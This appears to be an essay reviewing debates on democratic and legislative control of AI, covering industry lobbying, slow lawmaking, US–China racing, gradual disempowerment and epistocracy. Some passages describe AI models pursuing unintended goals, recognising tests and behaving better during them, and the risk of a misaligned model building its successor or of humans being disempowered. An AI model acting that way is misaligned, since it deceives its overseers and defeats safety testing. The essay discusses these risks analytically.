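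Culpepper accepts that business has more resources, but thinks voters can still win on the few issues that hold their attention. This places him between scholars who believe that decisive voters control economic policy, much as the median voter theorem suggests, and those who believe that concentrated wealth usually prevails. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page supported the second view when they found that organised business groups influence American policy more than average citizens do.

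If this holds for AI, industry should lose on visible questions, such as whether to build a data centre in a town or whether chatbots may encourage children to harm themselves, and win on technical ones, such as how much computing power a company must use in training before a law covers its model. Both can happen in the same bill, if a popular safety law passes but lobbyists narrow what it covers. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies tried this with the EU's AI Act, pushing for higher computing thresholds and a broad exemption for open-source models.

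The outcome can also change after the vote. Public attention tends to fade once a law passes, just as an agency begins to write the detailed rules. Peltzman expects industry to have the most influence at this stage. A strict technical standard that survived years of quiet lobbying would therefore be much stronger evidence against this position than a newspaper headline about a new law.

### How issues become noisy

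The prediction is harder to test because salience changes. In March 2014 only 13 percent of British adults put Europe among their top three concerns for the next election, yet leaving the European Union soon dominated the country's politics. Morgan and Ibsen conclude that political actors create salience, and that scandals and crises can suddenly increase it. AI's low ranking in Gallup's polls may not last either. But companies can also try to keep the public uninterested in an issue, and Heinrich criticises earlier research for treating public attention as something that business merely has to accept. If companies help to keep attention low, quiet politics is partly a result of their power as well as a source of it.

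Companies can sometimes win even after an issue attracts public attention. German banks publicised an obscure dispute over how much capital European rules should require them to hold. They persuaded smaller businesses and unions that strict rules would make loans harder to get, and the European Union loosened the requirements. AI companies could similarly tell small firms that regulation would raise the price of the AI tools they use.

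In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) revised his account after a decade of populism. Politicians who attack experts and elites have made it harder for business to defend deals by pointing to its expertise. Business has also become more divided, and individual firms such as Google and Amazon now matter more than the associations that once spoke for whole industries. But he thinks that structural power has become more important and that backroom deals continue. In Hungary, for example, Viktor Orbán's government taxed foreign banks heavily while maintaining generous, quiet arrangements with German carmakers.

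He worries most about the media. Voters can discipline politicians on a noisy issue only if they learn what the politicians did, and Culpepper originally relied on journalists to tell them, since journalists want a good story. That works less well when supporters of different parties follow different news. An AI accident might then attract a great deal of attention without producing any shared demand that officials would fear to ignore.

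### Companies that disagree, and companies that ask for rules

Critics of this position reply that different parts of industry want different things from AI policy. A company that trains models may want the law to place duties on the businesses that use them, while those businesses want the reverse. Developers who give their models away object to rules that their closed competitors could accept. When large British banks faced new rules after the 2008 financial crisis, each concentrated on its own problems, which made it easier for the government to act.

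Other organised groups will also influence AI policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, many of whom have strong lobbies. Olson's reasoning applies to them too, and they could defeat AI companies on some bills. But they would be protecting their incomes, so their victories might do little to make AI safer for everyone else.

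Some frontier developers have asked for regulation. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable models. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect the public. Another suspected that large companies might want to make their existing practices law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. A third said some large companies may support regulation for political advantage when their competitors are doing something unpopular. The study also cites reporting that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

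People who expect industry to decide explain such requests by saying that established companies may want rules that burden their rivals. A fixed cost is a heavier burden for a small firm. A $20 million safety assessment would take 1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $2 billion and 40 percent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), large drug companies are far better able than small ones to bear the cost of proving that medicines work, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Hewlett-Packard lobbied for stricter environmental controls to raise its competitors' costs.

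There is less evidence that a desire to use regulation against competitors drives AI policy. The subject came up in only three of the 17 expert interviews in early 2024. One expert thought legal barriers hardly mattered when training a leading model could cost a billion dollars anyway. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. Accusations of capture can also be self-interested, since investors who oppose regulation have accused developers who support it.

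The explanation also risks becoming impossible to disprove if companies' opposition to a rule and their support for it both count as signs that industry is in control. The details of a rule are a better test. An assessment that applies only to the few companies training the largest models does not burden small competitors, and one that requires more than those companies already do is unlikely to be a disguised favour to them. Even a rule that helps a large developer may be worth having if it prevents serious accidents. Drug testing, for example, protects patients while favouring large drug companies.

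## The case that political routes are too indirect and too slow for safety

Some of the people most worried about catastrophic AI accidents think that even a legislature free of industry influence might fail to make AI safe. They often support mandatory testing but expect it to achieve little, because the danger comes from how developers train models and may arrive before lawmakers are ready. Some also fear that other countries will not show the same restraint, or that AI will eventually weaken citizens' control over their governments.

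### A law can require a process but not an aligned system

Laws apply to people and companies. A legislature can order a developer to run a test, keep records or delay a release, and can punish one that refuses. But because a model's values come from training, a legislature cannot order the company to add a line of code that makes the model honest. If a statute required AI systems to be honest, developers would not know how to guarantee it. Inspectors could not confirm it either, since nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its internal workings.

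Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this argument furthest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and that these systems may pursue something other than what their training rewarded. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet, energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. A system that behaved well in training could likewise pursue something unintended once it had more options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this of any superintelligence (a system far better than people at nearly every mental task) built with current methods, and they think it would kill everyone.

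Tests before release offer only limited protection. Suppose an assessor runs 3,000 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the model failed once in 1,000 uses, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be about 5 percent (0.999 to the power of 3,000), so the assessor can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But a model that handles ten million requests a day could still fail thousands of times. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Nobody can safely test a model by giving it control of a real power grid, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

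The best reply is that safety laws seldom depend on a full understanding of the product. Doctors prescribe some medicines without knowing exactly how they work. The law requires the manufacturer to show through trials that a drug is safe and effective enough to sell, and regulators can withdraw it later. A legislature could put the same burden of proof on AI developers.

Governments can also protect whatever a dangerous system might attack. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. For example, a law could require hospitals to keep offline backups of their records, which would help against both a badly trained model and a criminal using a well-trained one.

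This reply is persuasive for accidents that people can survive and learn from. A dangerous drug harms some patients before regulators stop its sale, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would get a second attempt with a superintelligence. If they are right, no developer could currently meet a serious burden of proof, and a law that imposed one would amount to a ban. Their argument therefore counts against laws that let development continue under supervision, but not against legislation in general.

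### Legislatures are slow, and AI research is speeding up

Lawmakers also have to act at the right time, a problem Collingridge (1980) called the dilemma of control. People can easily change a technology early in its development, but they cannot yet predict its social effects. By the time they understand those effects, the technology is often too embedded in society to control easily.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology keeps changing, and its effects become clear only after companies have sold it widely and people have adjusted their work and habits to it. Widespread use shows regulators which controls they need, but it also creates groups with an interest in keeping the technology as it is. Shen (2026) thinks AI makes this dilemma worse because models change quickly, their workings are opaque and the same technology spreads across many sectors.

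The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks lawmakers may have very little time left. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

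Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. It estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this they infer that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. At that pace, a law that took two years to pass and enforce would take effect after the equivalent of 3.4 years of progress at the old rate. That figure would rise if better AI sped up research further.

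The forecast rests on simple extrapolations of recent trends, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and on a fuller model that allows for AI speeding up its own development. The fuller model gave a median of February 2027, but the date moved later when the forecasters added an estimate of how fast progress had been in May.

The group's record is a reason to take its forecasts seriously but cautiously. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure the forecasters later revised to about 75 percent. But the group's more recent forecasts seem to have been too slow. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.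 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, changed little. Even the group's most aggressive model then gave less than a 4 percent chance of the acceleration that the group inferred from METR's report three months later.

That surprise could mean that AI is advancing faster than even its closest observers expected, or that METR's estimate is too high. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues call this report the biggest single influence on their revision. A legislature shouldn't treat 2027 as a settled date or plan as if such systems were certainly decades away.

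Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI's capabilities to improve quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so set the pace of social change. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly, partly because of safety concerns. If so, governments would have more time to notice problems and respond.

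They also question whether AI can take over research as quickly as Lifland and colleagues expect. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. But those agents predate the newest models, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

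The disagreement matters most for dangers that arise inside an AI company. Slow adoption by hospitals, schools and banks gives lawmakers time to deal with harms that occur there. It would not help if a company used a misaligned model to design the next one before releasing either. Lifland and colleagues worry about this scenario, in which a law that applied only at release could come too late.

Lawmakers can respond to the dilemma without better forecasts. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can reverse, correct and adapt when they turn out to be wrong. A legislature could follow this advice by letting an agency revise testing thresholds without a new statute, and by requiring companies to keep the ability to withdraw a dangerous model. It could also give regulators access to models that developers use internally.

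Governments are sometimes involved in a technology from early on. *How the State Built This AI Moment*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff uses the phrase "law-lag narrative" for the old story that technology advances while lawmakers try to catch up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) points out that American research spending and tax relief supported the computing industry from which today's AI companies grew. Governments that help to build a technology can attach conditions to their support before anyone knows its full effects. But research grants give them less influence over companies that can raise large sums privately.

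### One country's restraint may help its rivals

A country that requires lengthy testing may also lose its lead to one that does not. If the rival then builds the most powerful systems with fewer precautions, the testing law will have weakened the country that passed it without making the world safer. Fear of China may be justified even though it can be a convenient lobbying argument for AI companies.

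Game theorists would call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by not cooperating, even though both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose the United States and China can each test their models thoroughly or race ahead. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with the American value first.

| | China tests | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
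| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States gains one point by racing. China has the same incentive, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each if neither had raced.

Different beliefs about the danger would change the result. If each government thought that accidents from racing would reduce its own country's payoff by more than one point, it would test whatever its rival did. But if a government believed that its rival's recklessness would cause a global disaster anyway, testing at home would seem pointless, and the government would want an agreement it could verify. Evidence that AI is dangerous could therefore weaken the race, if leaders believed it and saw how restraint could help.

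Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can also have reason to show restraint. Suppose each country tests for as long as the other does, but races permanently if the other cheats. With the values in the table, a cheater gains one point immediately and loses two in every later round. Cooperation can then last if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay mainly about a different threat, expects competition between leading states to work this way, and adds that agreement is easier because only a few states and companies lead in AI. But the essay discusses a world where alignment is largely solved, and the race is most dangerous before that point. If the first country to automate AI research gained a permanent advantage, there might be no later round in which to punish it.

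Rivals may also regulate more than their critics expect. Chesterman (2023) notes that the laws China adopted in 2021 and 2022 incorporated norms close to those of the European Union and international organisations. China adopted these laws even though many observers thought its loose approach to personal data gave its AI companies a great advantage. However, a government that protects personal data might still refuse to delay its most capable models.

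A country with a lead can delay somewhat without falling behind. If American developers were nine months ahead, for example, they could spend six months on testing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*, the AI Futures team predicted that the United States would stay ahead in the near future. In its November update, the team added that China could probably steal the training method for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Theft would shorten the American lead and leave less time for testing. It would also weaken the case for racing, because China could soon copy each American advance. Better security at AI companies would therefore make it safer for the United States to slow down.

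### When governments no longer need their citizens' work

Elections might lose some of their power even if nobody abolished them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that citizens influence the state partly because it needs them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If AI took over most of this work, officials would have less reason to care what citizens wanted, and citizens would have fewer ways to make them respect election results.

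*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* gives a historical version of the argument. Industrialisation brought many workers together in cities, where they could organise, protest and strike. Modern states came to rely on these workers' taxes and willingness to make sacrifices in war. The essay treats the link between these changes and democracy as a hypothesis, since scholars have no single accepted theory of what caused it.

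If taxes on work supply 70 percent of a government's revenue, a strike that stops half the country's work costs the government about 35 percent of its revenue while the strike lasts. If taxes on work supplied only 10 percent, and AI companies paid most of the rest, the same strike would cost it 5 percent, and it could wait much longer before making concessions.

No one has observed an economy in which AI does most of the work, so supporters of the argument look to countries that depend on oil. A *rentier state* gets much of its income from rents, such as oil revenue, that few of its people help to produce. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) warns that AI could give governments a similar income, and urges them to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. The paper overstates the comparison when it says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi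 Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and are better examples of a different danger, in which a government provides for its citizens materially but gives them little power.

Political scientists have long debated whether oil has this effect. Ross (2013) concludes in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. One explanation is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously on supporters. In Ross's data, no country with high oil and gas income successfully became democratic between 1960 and 2006.

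The pattern does not prove that oil caused the lack of democracy. Weak institutions might both keep a country authoritarian and prevent it from developing other industries, leaving it dependent on oil. To reduce the influence of lasting differences between countries, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, examined whether countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on natural resources. They found no such effect, and many of their calculations pointed to a "resource blessing" instead.

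Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with at least $100 of oil income per person became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate. With a threshold of $500 per person, the difference was fivefold.

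Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies took most of the profit from oil outside the West. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. Data that go back to 1800 therefore include many decades in which rulers had little oil money to use against democracy. Haber and Menaldo also observed that most of the 53 resource-reliant states they studied had eventually become more democratic. Andersen and Ross reply that the relevant comparison is with countries without oil, which had moved further toward democracy.

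Their reanalysis answers much of Haber and Menaldo's challenge, but it only partly supports the fear about AI. Ross finds that oil helps dictatorships survive, but studies disagree about its effect on existing democracies, and there are few oil-rich democracies to study. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) combined earlier results and found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, though it varied considerably between regions and institutions. A large income from AI might therefore be less likely to undermine an established democracy with strong courts and parties than to keep a dictatorship from opening up.

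AI income might go to companies rather than the state. The history of oil before the 1970s suggests that this could spare citizens one danger, because the government would not become rich independently of them. But it would leave much of the country's wealth with a few companies that could use it to influence politics. AI might also replace most human labour, which oil never did, so evidence from oil states could understate how much bargaining power citizens would lose.

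*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that all of humanity would lose control this way unless AI was also misaligned. People would still own the companies and the machines, so income would flow to them even if nobody earned wages. Governments could tax it and share it out. The leaders of powerful states and companies would also have strong reasons to avoid losing their own power, and honest AI advisers to help them. The essay therefore considers it more likely that power would become concentrated in a small group. That is a serious objection to the idea that everyone would be disempowered, but ordinary voters could still lose their power.

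*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that the profits from automation have to go somewhere. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people may keep the vote, but doubt that it will have much effect once governments can do without voters' work, taxes and cooperation.

Jedlička offers a better answer by questioning whether citizens would let that happen. He criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for describing feedback that worsens the problem while neglecting feedback that could slow or reverse it. People act on what they expect, so customers who believe their bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Workers who expect to lose their bargaining power might organise, strike or vote for new protections while they still have it. Jedlička cannot show that they will succeed, and he expects that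 the conflict itself could be highly disruptive. But his argument gives citizens a reason to secure legal rights and a share of AI income while officials still depend on them.

### What the sceptics would do instead

Some people who distrust political routes to safety would put technical research first. Better ways to shape and verify a model's aims would help under almost any government, and would give legislators a standard worth requiring. But this research may take longer than the forecasts for 2027 allow, and it would not settle whose values the models should follow.

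Others would rely on expert agencies that are partly insulated from day-to-day politics, as many central banks are. Such an agency could employ its own engineers, inspect models before release and change its rules faster than a legislature can change the law. But elected officials would still have to create it, fund it and resist pressure to weaken it. Its technical decisions would also attract little public attention, which is when Culpepper expects business to have the most influence.

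Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or substantially slow the most advanced work. Ideally, the whole industry would pause together, and governments would then reach an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build more capable systems would leave humanity in an extremely bad position.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the development of more capable AI worldwide. They would place powerful computer chips under international monitoring, with a threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Governments would have to enforce the ban, by force if necessary, even against countries that refused to sign.

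Such a halt would be much harder to achieve politically than a testing law. If the United States joined through a formal treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise that leaders are unlikely to act without public support, and urge readers to contact their representatives and join lawful protests. In Quinnipiac's September poll, only a minority favoured stopping development, far fewer than supported mandatory safety standards. Supporters of a halt would have to win over more of the public quickly and then keep enough support through several elections, since a new government could withdraw from the agreement.

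## The case against majority control of AI

Even if voters could control AI quickly and effectively, they might use that power badly. They could misjudge a technology that few of them understand, force their values on people who disagree, or ignore everyone outside their country. Some critics who raise these dangers would restrict the vote, but others only want to limit what a majority may decide, or to give a say to people who can't vote in national elections.

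### What voters know

The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks universal suffrage is unjust. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011), he imagines three juries. One ignores the evidence, one relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and one convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that a government should not enforce any of these verdicts, even a correct one, because the jurors reached it so badly. His "competence principle" holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to significantly alter their prospects, as a result of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision.

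Brennan applies this principle to voters because a vote gives each person a little power over everyone else. He wants citizens to show some competence before they get that power, a system he calls epistocracy. Democracies already deny children the vote on grounds of incompetence, so he considers every democracy weakly epistocratic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes some of his options in a review of *Against Democracy*. Citizens might have to pass an exam, such as the civics test for new Americans, to get a vote or extra votes, or a council of knowledgeable people could veto democratic decisions.

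Most people in Verasight's poll did not know enough to say whom they trusted to judge a model's safety. This seems to strengthen the case for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, but a civics test would not show who understands AI. A council with only a veto would leave companies in charge whenever it blocked a law. Brennan also defends his principle by saying that it is unjust to expose people to undue risk. A company that releases a dangerous model does this too, so his reasoning does little to support leaving AI to its developers.

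Brennan admits that epistocracy would also be unjust, since reasonable people could object to any way of deciding who is competent. He still thinks it would be less unjust than democracy and would probably produce better results. But it might be less stable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues that people who lose an election keep cooperating because they have a reasonable prospect of winning later. People who failed Brennan's exam would have no such prospect, so they would have less reason to accept an AI policy they disliked.

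Other research casts doubt on whether knowledge makes people better voters. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue against the "folk theory" that thoughtful citizens steer the government through elections. They find that even well-informed voters mostly choose parties and candidates based on social identity and party loyalty.

Musgrave explains in *Is Democracy Bunk?* that even the power to remove failing officials is useful only if voters can judge their performance accurately. Achen and Bartels think voters often cannot. In their best-known example, President Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in New Jersey's beach counties in 1916, after sharks killed four people there. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later examined shark attacks across American history and found no systematic effect on elections, so this example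 is weak evidence. The worry is still reasonable for AI, because voters might punish whoever held office during an accident, even if an earlier government or another country had caused it.

If Achen and Bartels are right, Brennan's exam would not solve the problem. Brookings' *Rise of the Libertarian technocrats* recounts that Brennan divides citizens into apathetic "hobbits", engaged but biased "hooligans", and "vulcans" who think scientifically. A knowledge test would exclude many hobbits but admit well-read hooligans. Achen and Bartels do not propose restricting the vote. Their findings support the fear that industry will decide, because, as Carrol writes in *Book Review*, voting by party loyalty leaves democracy open to exploitation by powerful and unscrupulous people. *From the Folk Theory to Symbolic Politics* accepts their diagnosis but doubts that competition between elites is the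 solution.

### Whether groups can reason better than their members

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks a large group can decide well even if many of its members would not on their own. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) attributes this to cognitive diversity, the different ways people see a problem and try to solve it. In her example, the film *Twelve Angry Men*, eleven jurors are ready to convict until one dissenter makes them discuss the evidence, and their different perspectives lead them to the right verdict.

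Voting can also help, because people who use different methods make different mistakes. Suppose three people estimate how many months of testing would reveal a model's main dangers, and the true answer is 10. They guess 4, 10 and 13. Their average guess, 9, is off by one month, while their individual guesses are off by three months on average. But if all three had read the same misleading article and guessed 3, 4 and 5, their average guess would be off by six months, the same as their average individual error.

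Landemore accepts that a majority will amplify errors that most people share, but she considers such errors unlikely if voters are minimally sophisticated and society encourages dissent. That may be too optimistic about AI, since few voters have direct experience of the most dangerous systems and many depend on the same reports about them. Averaging also doesn't guarantee a better answer than the best individual's. In the example, one person was exactly right, but epistocrats would have difficulty identifying that person in advance.

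Her argument about discussion relies on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that, under certain conditions, diverse problem-solvers outperform the most able ones. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that these conditions cannot hold when there are only two options. The theorem assumes that nobody can always find the best answer alone, but that for any worse answer, someone can improve on it. With two options, anyone who can improve on the wrong answer must reach the right one, and so can always find the best answer alone. The theorem therefore doesn't support a yes-or-no vote on a data centre, though it might still apply to a discussion of many possible testing rules.

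Crooked Timber's *No-Bullshit Democracy* (2023) replies more cautiously to Brennan and other libertarian critics. It argues that under the right conditions, individual biases need not ruin a group's decisions, and it proposes studying which kinds of groups succeed or fail. Brennan and Landemore continued their dispute in *Debating Democracy* (2022), which includes a chapter by Landemore against epistocracy.

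Expert agencies would address much of the objection that voters know too little. Voters could choose officials and broad goals, and engineers could design the tests. Brennan would still object to incompetent voters choosing the officials, but most other critics' arguments about voters' knowledge apply only to deciding technical questions by popular vote.

But experts on testing are not necessarily experts on values. Steingrüber and Baum describe a way for specialists in ethics to choose values without knowing which moral theory is true. The specialists could "maximise expected choiceworthiness" by scoring each option under every theory and weighting the scores by how likely each theory is to be right. As an example with invented numbers, suppose they must decide whether an AI assistant should help an adult plan a dangerous solo climb.

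| Option | Theory that puts freedom first (60% likely) | Theory that puts preventing harm first (40% likely) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 10 | −30 | −6 |
| Refuse | −5 | 0 | −3 |

The assistant should refuse, even though the experts think the theory that favours helping is more likely to be right. But if they had scored the harm at −20 instead of −30, helping would have won, with a score of −2 against −3 for refusing. People who disagree about the theories will probably disagree about the scores too, so the method still needs a fair way to settle these disagreements. Steingrüber and Baum prefer a mixture of expert and public judgement. For example, the public could identify the considerations that matter, and experts could add any that it missed.

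### When the majority's values differ from a minority's

A well-informed majority can still treat a minority badly. Andy Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* distinguishes two ideas of democracy. In a pluralist democracy, people with very different beliefs share control of the government but cannot force one way of life on each other. In a homogenising democracy, the majority tries to organise all of society around its values. Masley imagines a town where 80 percent of people are Catholic and 10 percent are Muslim. If residents could vote on every new building, the Catholics could block a mosque simply because they consider Islam false.

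Masley sees the same impulse in campaigners who say that nobody is asking for data centres. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots every day, and he thinks these campaigners are trying to exclude those users from the debate. If a quarter of the public liked a product, half hated it and the rest were indifferent, he would still want the product to exist.

The mosque comparison works only if opponents mainly object to other people's choices. Neighbours can also object to a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills, and they have a fair claim to vote on burdens they would bear. Masley replies that data centres do not seem to burden their neighbours more than other industries do. If he is right about a particular site, the case for a local veto there is weaker.

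Masley also opposes training chatbots to reflect majority opinion. He cites a poll in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, president of the slaveholding Confederacy, positively than negatively, though he acknowledges that some may have confused Davis with Thomas Jefferson. He would prefer communities with radically different beliefs to have their own powerful models.

Libertarians argue that individual choice can satisfy more people than majority rule. If 60 of 100 people want a cautious AI assistant and 40 want a blunt one, a vote gives 40 people the wrong product, while a market can give all 100 what they want. The legal scholar Ilya Somin adds that people have more reason to inform themselves when their own choice decides what they get. A shopper who picks a bad assistant has to use it, whereas one uninformed vote almost never changes an election.

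But choosing one's own assistant does not protect against what other people do with theirs. Masley thinks people should have democratic control over catastrophic risks from AI, just as they should over whether their neighbours may own nuclear weapons. He also wants elected representatives to respond to the wealth and power that AI companies are accumulating.

The liberal argument therefore counts against majority control of opinions and personal choices, but is compatible with strict safety laws. Constitutional rights are the obvious protection against such control. In the United States, for example, the First Amendment would prevent Congress from requiring every chatbot to promote Christianity. But these rights mostly restrain governments. If everyone had to use one company's assistant, users would need competition law or a legal right to switch to protect them from the company's values.

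### Whether more participation is worth the cost

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich accepts democratic government but opposes calls for more people to participate directly in more decisions about AI. He thinks these calls rest on weak grounds and duplicate the work of existing institutions. He also argues that participation leads to injustice because it takes resources, and that it can create moral problems because of what the public overlooks. He considers it the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate its supporters. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. An agency could do this by publishing its reasons and answering objections from the people its rules affect.

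Himmelreich finds the grounds for participation in AI weak, according to *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024). He argues that participation takes substantial resources, so it needs a justification, such as coercive power or pervasive effects on people's lives. In his view, AI does not create new coercion, since a court that uses an algorithm was already coercive, and the pervasive effects come from the social structures around the technology.

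Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, because medicine, finance and the courts depend on it. They acknowledge that this is a broader meaning of coercion than usual, and it may be too broad. People can't opt out of electricity either, but few would conclude that the public should help design power stations. Their point about pervasive effects is more persuasive. Developers build values into a system, for example when they define what counts as fair, and those values affect the people who live with it. Himmelreich's paper also predates ChatGPT. General-purpose models that strangers can use for cyberattacks create dangers that the earlier algorithms used by courts and agencies did not.

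Asking representative groups to participate, rather than everyone, is a good answer to the objection that participation takes too much time. If 100 million adults each spent two hours on one AI question, they would use 200 million hours, about a year's work for 100,000 people. A panel of 150 people who each spent 40 hours would use 6,000 hours, about three years' work for one person. Small panels are also less likely to favour people with free time, provided the organisers pay the members. But Maas and Moreno Inglés warn that companies can use participation to make their products look legitimate while keeping control. They want participants to have real power, including the power to refuse a system altogether.

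In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that developers can treat the people they affect as equals only by listening to them, whether or not this improves decisions. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) on an algorithm that divided goods among members of a group. Participants thought the algorithm fairer when they could discuss and change the result, even though 80 percent of groups changed nothing, but having it explained to them had no such effect. Wielinga and Buijsman recognise that participants may have discovered that the original division was the best available. The experiment also measured whether people felt fairly treated, and a company could create that feeling without giving up any power.

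Himmelreich's claim that participation duplicates existing institutions is hard to defend where those institutions do little, as with Trump's voluntary agreement on safety assessments. *From Technocracy to Democracy* finds that the AI governance measures it examines favour technical expertise and markets over public participation, and do little about the lack of democratic control. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) argues that eight common objections to democratising AI are misconceptions, though it accepts that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Expert agencies could still address most of Himmelreich's concerns if legislatures gave them enough power and made them answer to the public.

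### People outside the electorate

Around 245 million people, about 3 percent of the world's population, are eligible to vote in American elections. Their government has more influence over the leading AI companies than any other, but its decisions affect billions of people who cannot vote for it. Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who should be included in a democratic decision.

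Voters who consider only their own interests may reject a rule that would benefit the world. Suppose a testing law would cost Americans $1 billion and prevent $3 billion of expected harm, 20 percent of it in the United States. Americans would pay $1 billion to avoid $600 million of harm to themselves, so self-interested American voters would reject the law, even though a worldwide electorate would have reason to support it.

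One proposed solution is to include everyone whose interests a decision affects. For a powerful AI model, that might mean nearly everyone alive. The principle is also circular, because who is affected depends partly on what the voters decide. A narrower principle includes only people whom the decision-maker can force to obey. It would give American residents a say over an American testing law but leave out a Kenyan whom an untested model might harm. Maas and Moreno Inglés let the public vary with the system, so that a medical tool needs a smaller group of participants than a product with worldwide reach, such as ChatGPT.

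A wider public would include people whose views AI developers find offensive. Masley quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, on a nine-member outside ethics board that Google set up. One member was the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose past remarks about gay and transgender people led to protests. Several members left, and the board collapsed within a week. Suleyman concluded that people must learn to sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with, including the Taliban. Masley has no interest in the Taliban's views on a private chatbot, but would reconsider if AI came to run all of society. His distinction is sensible, because a foreigner who can ignore a product has a much weaker claim to a say in it than one whom it could harm anyway.

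International bodies could represent foreigners, though not necessarily democratically. Each country has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Some member countries also have governments that their citizens cannot remove. A treaty with minimum safety standards could still protect people in countries that have no influence over AI companies.

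Children and future people need others to represent them. Parents can vote with their children in mind, and the demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving them extra votes on their children's behalf. Nobody can ask future people what they want. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 13 billion people would be born over the next century, more than 50 times the American electorate. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations but cannot veto laws. A constitution could offer stronger protection, for instance by requiring a supermajority for decisions about AI that later voters could not reverse.

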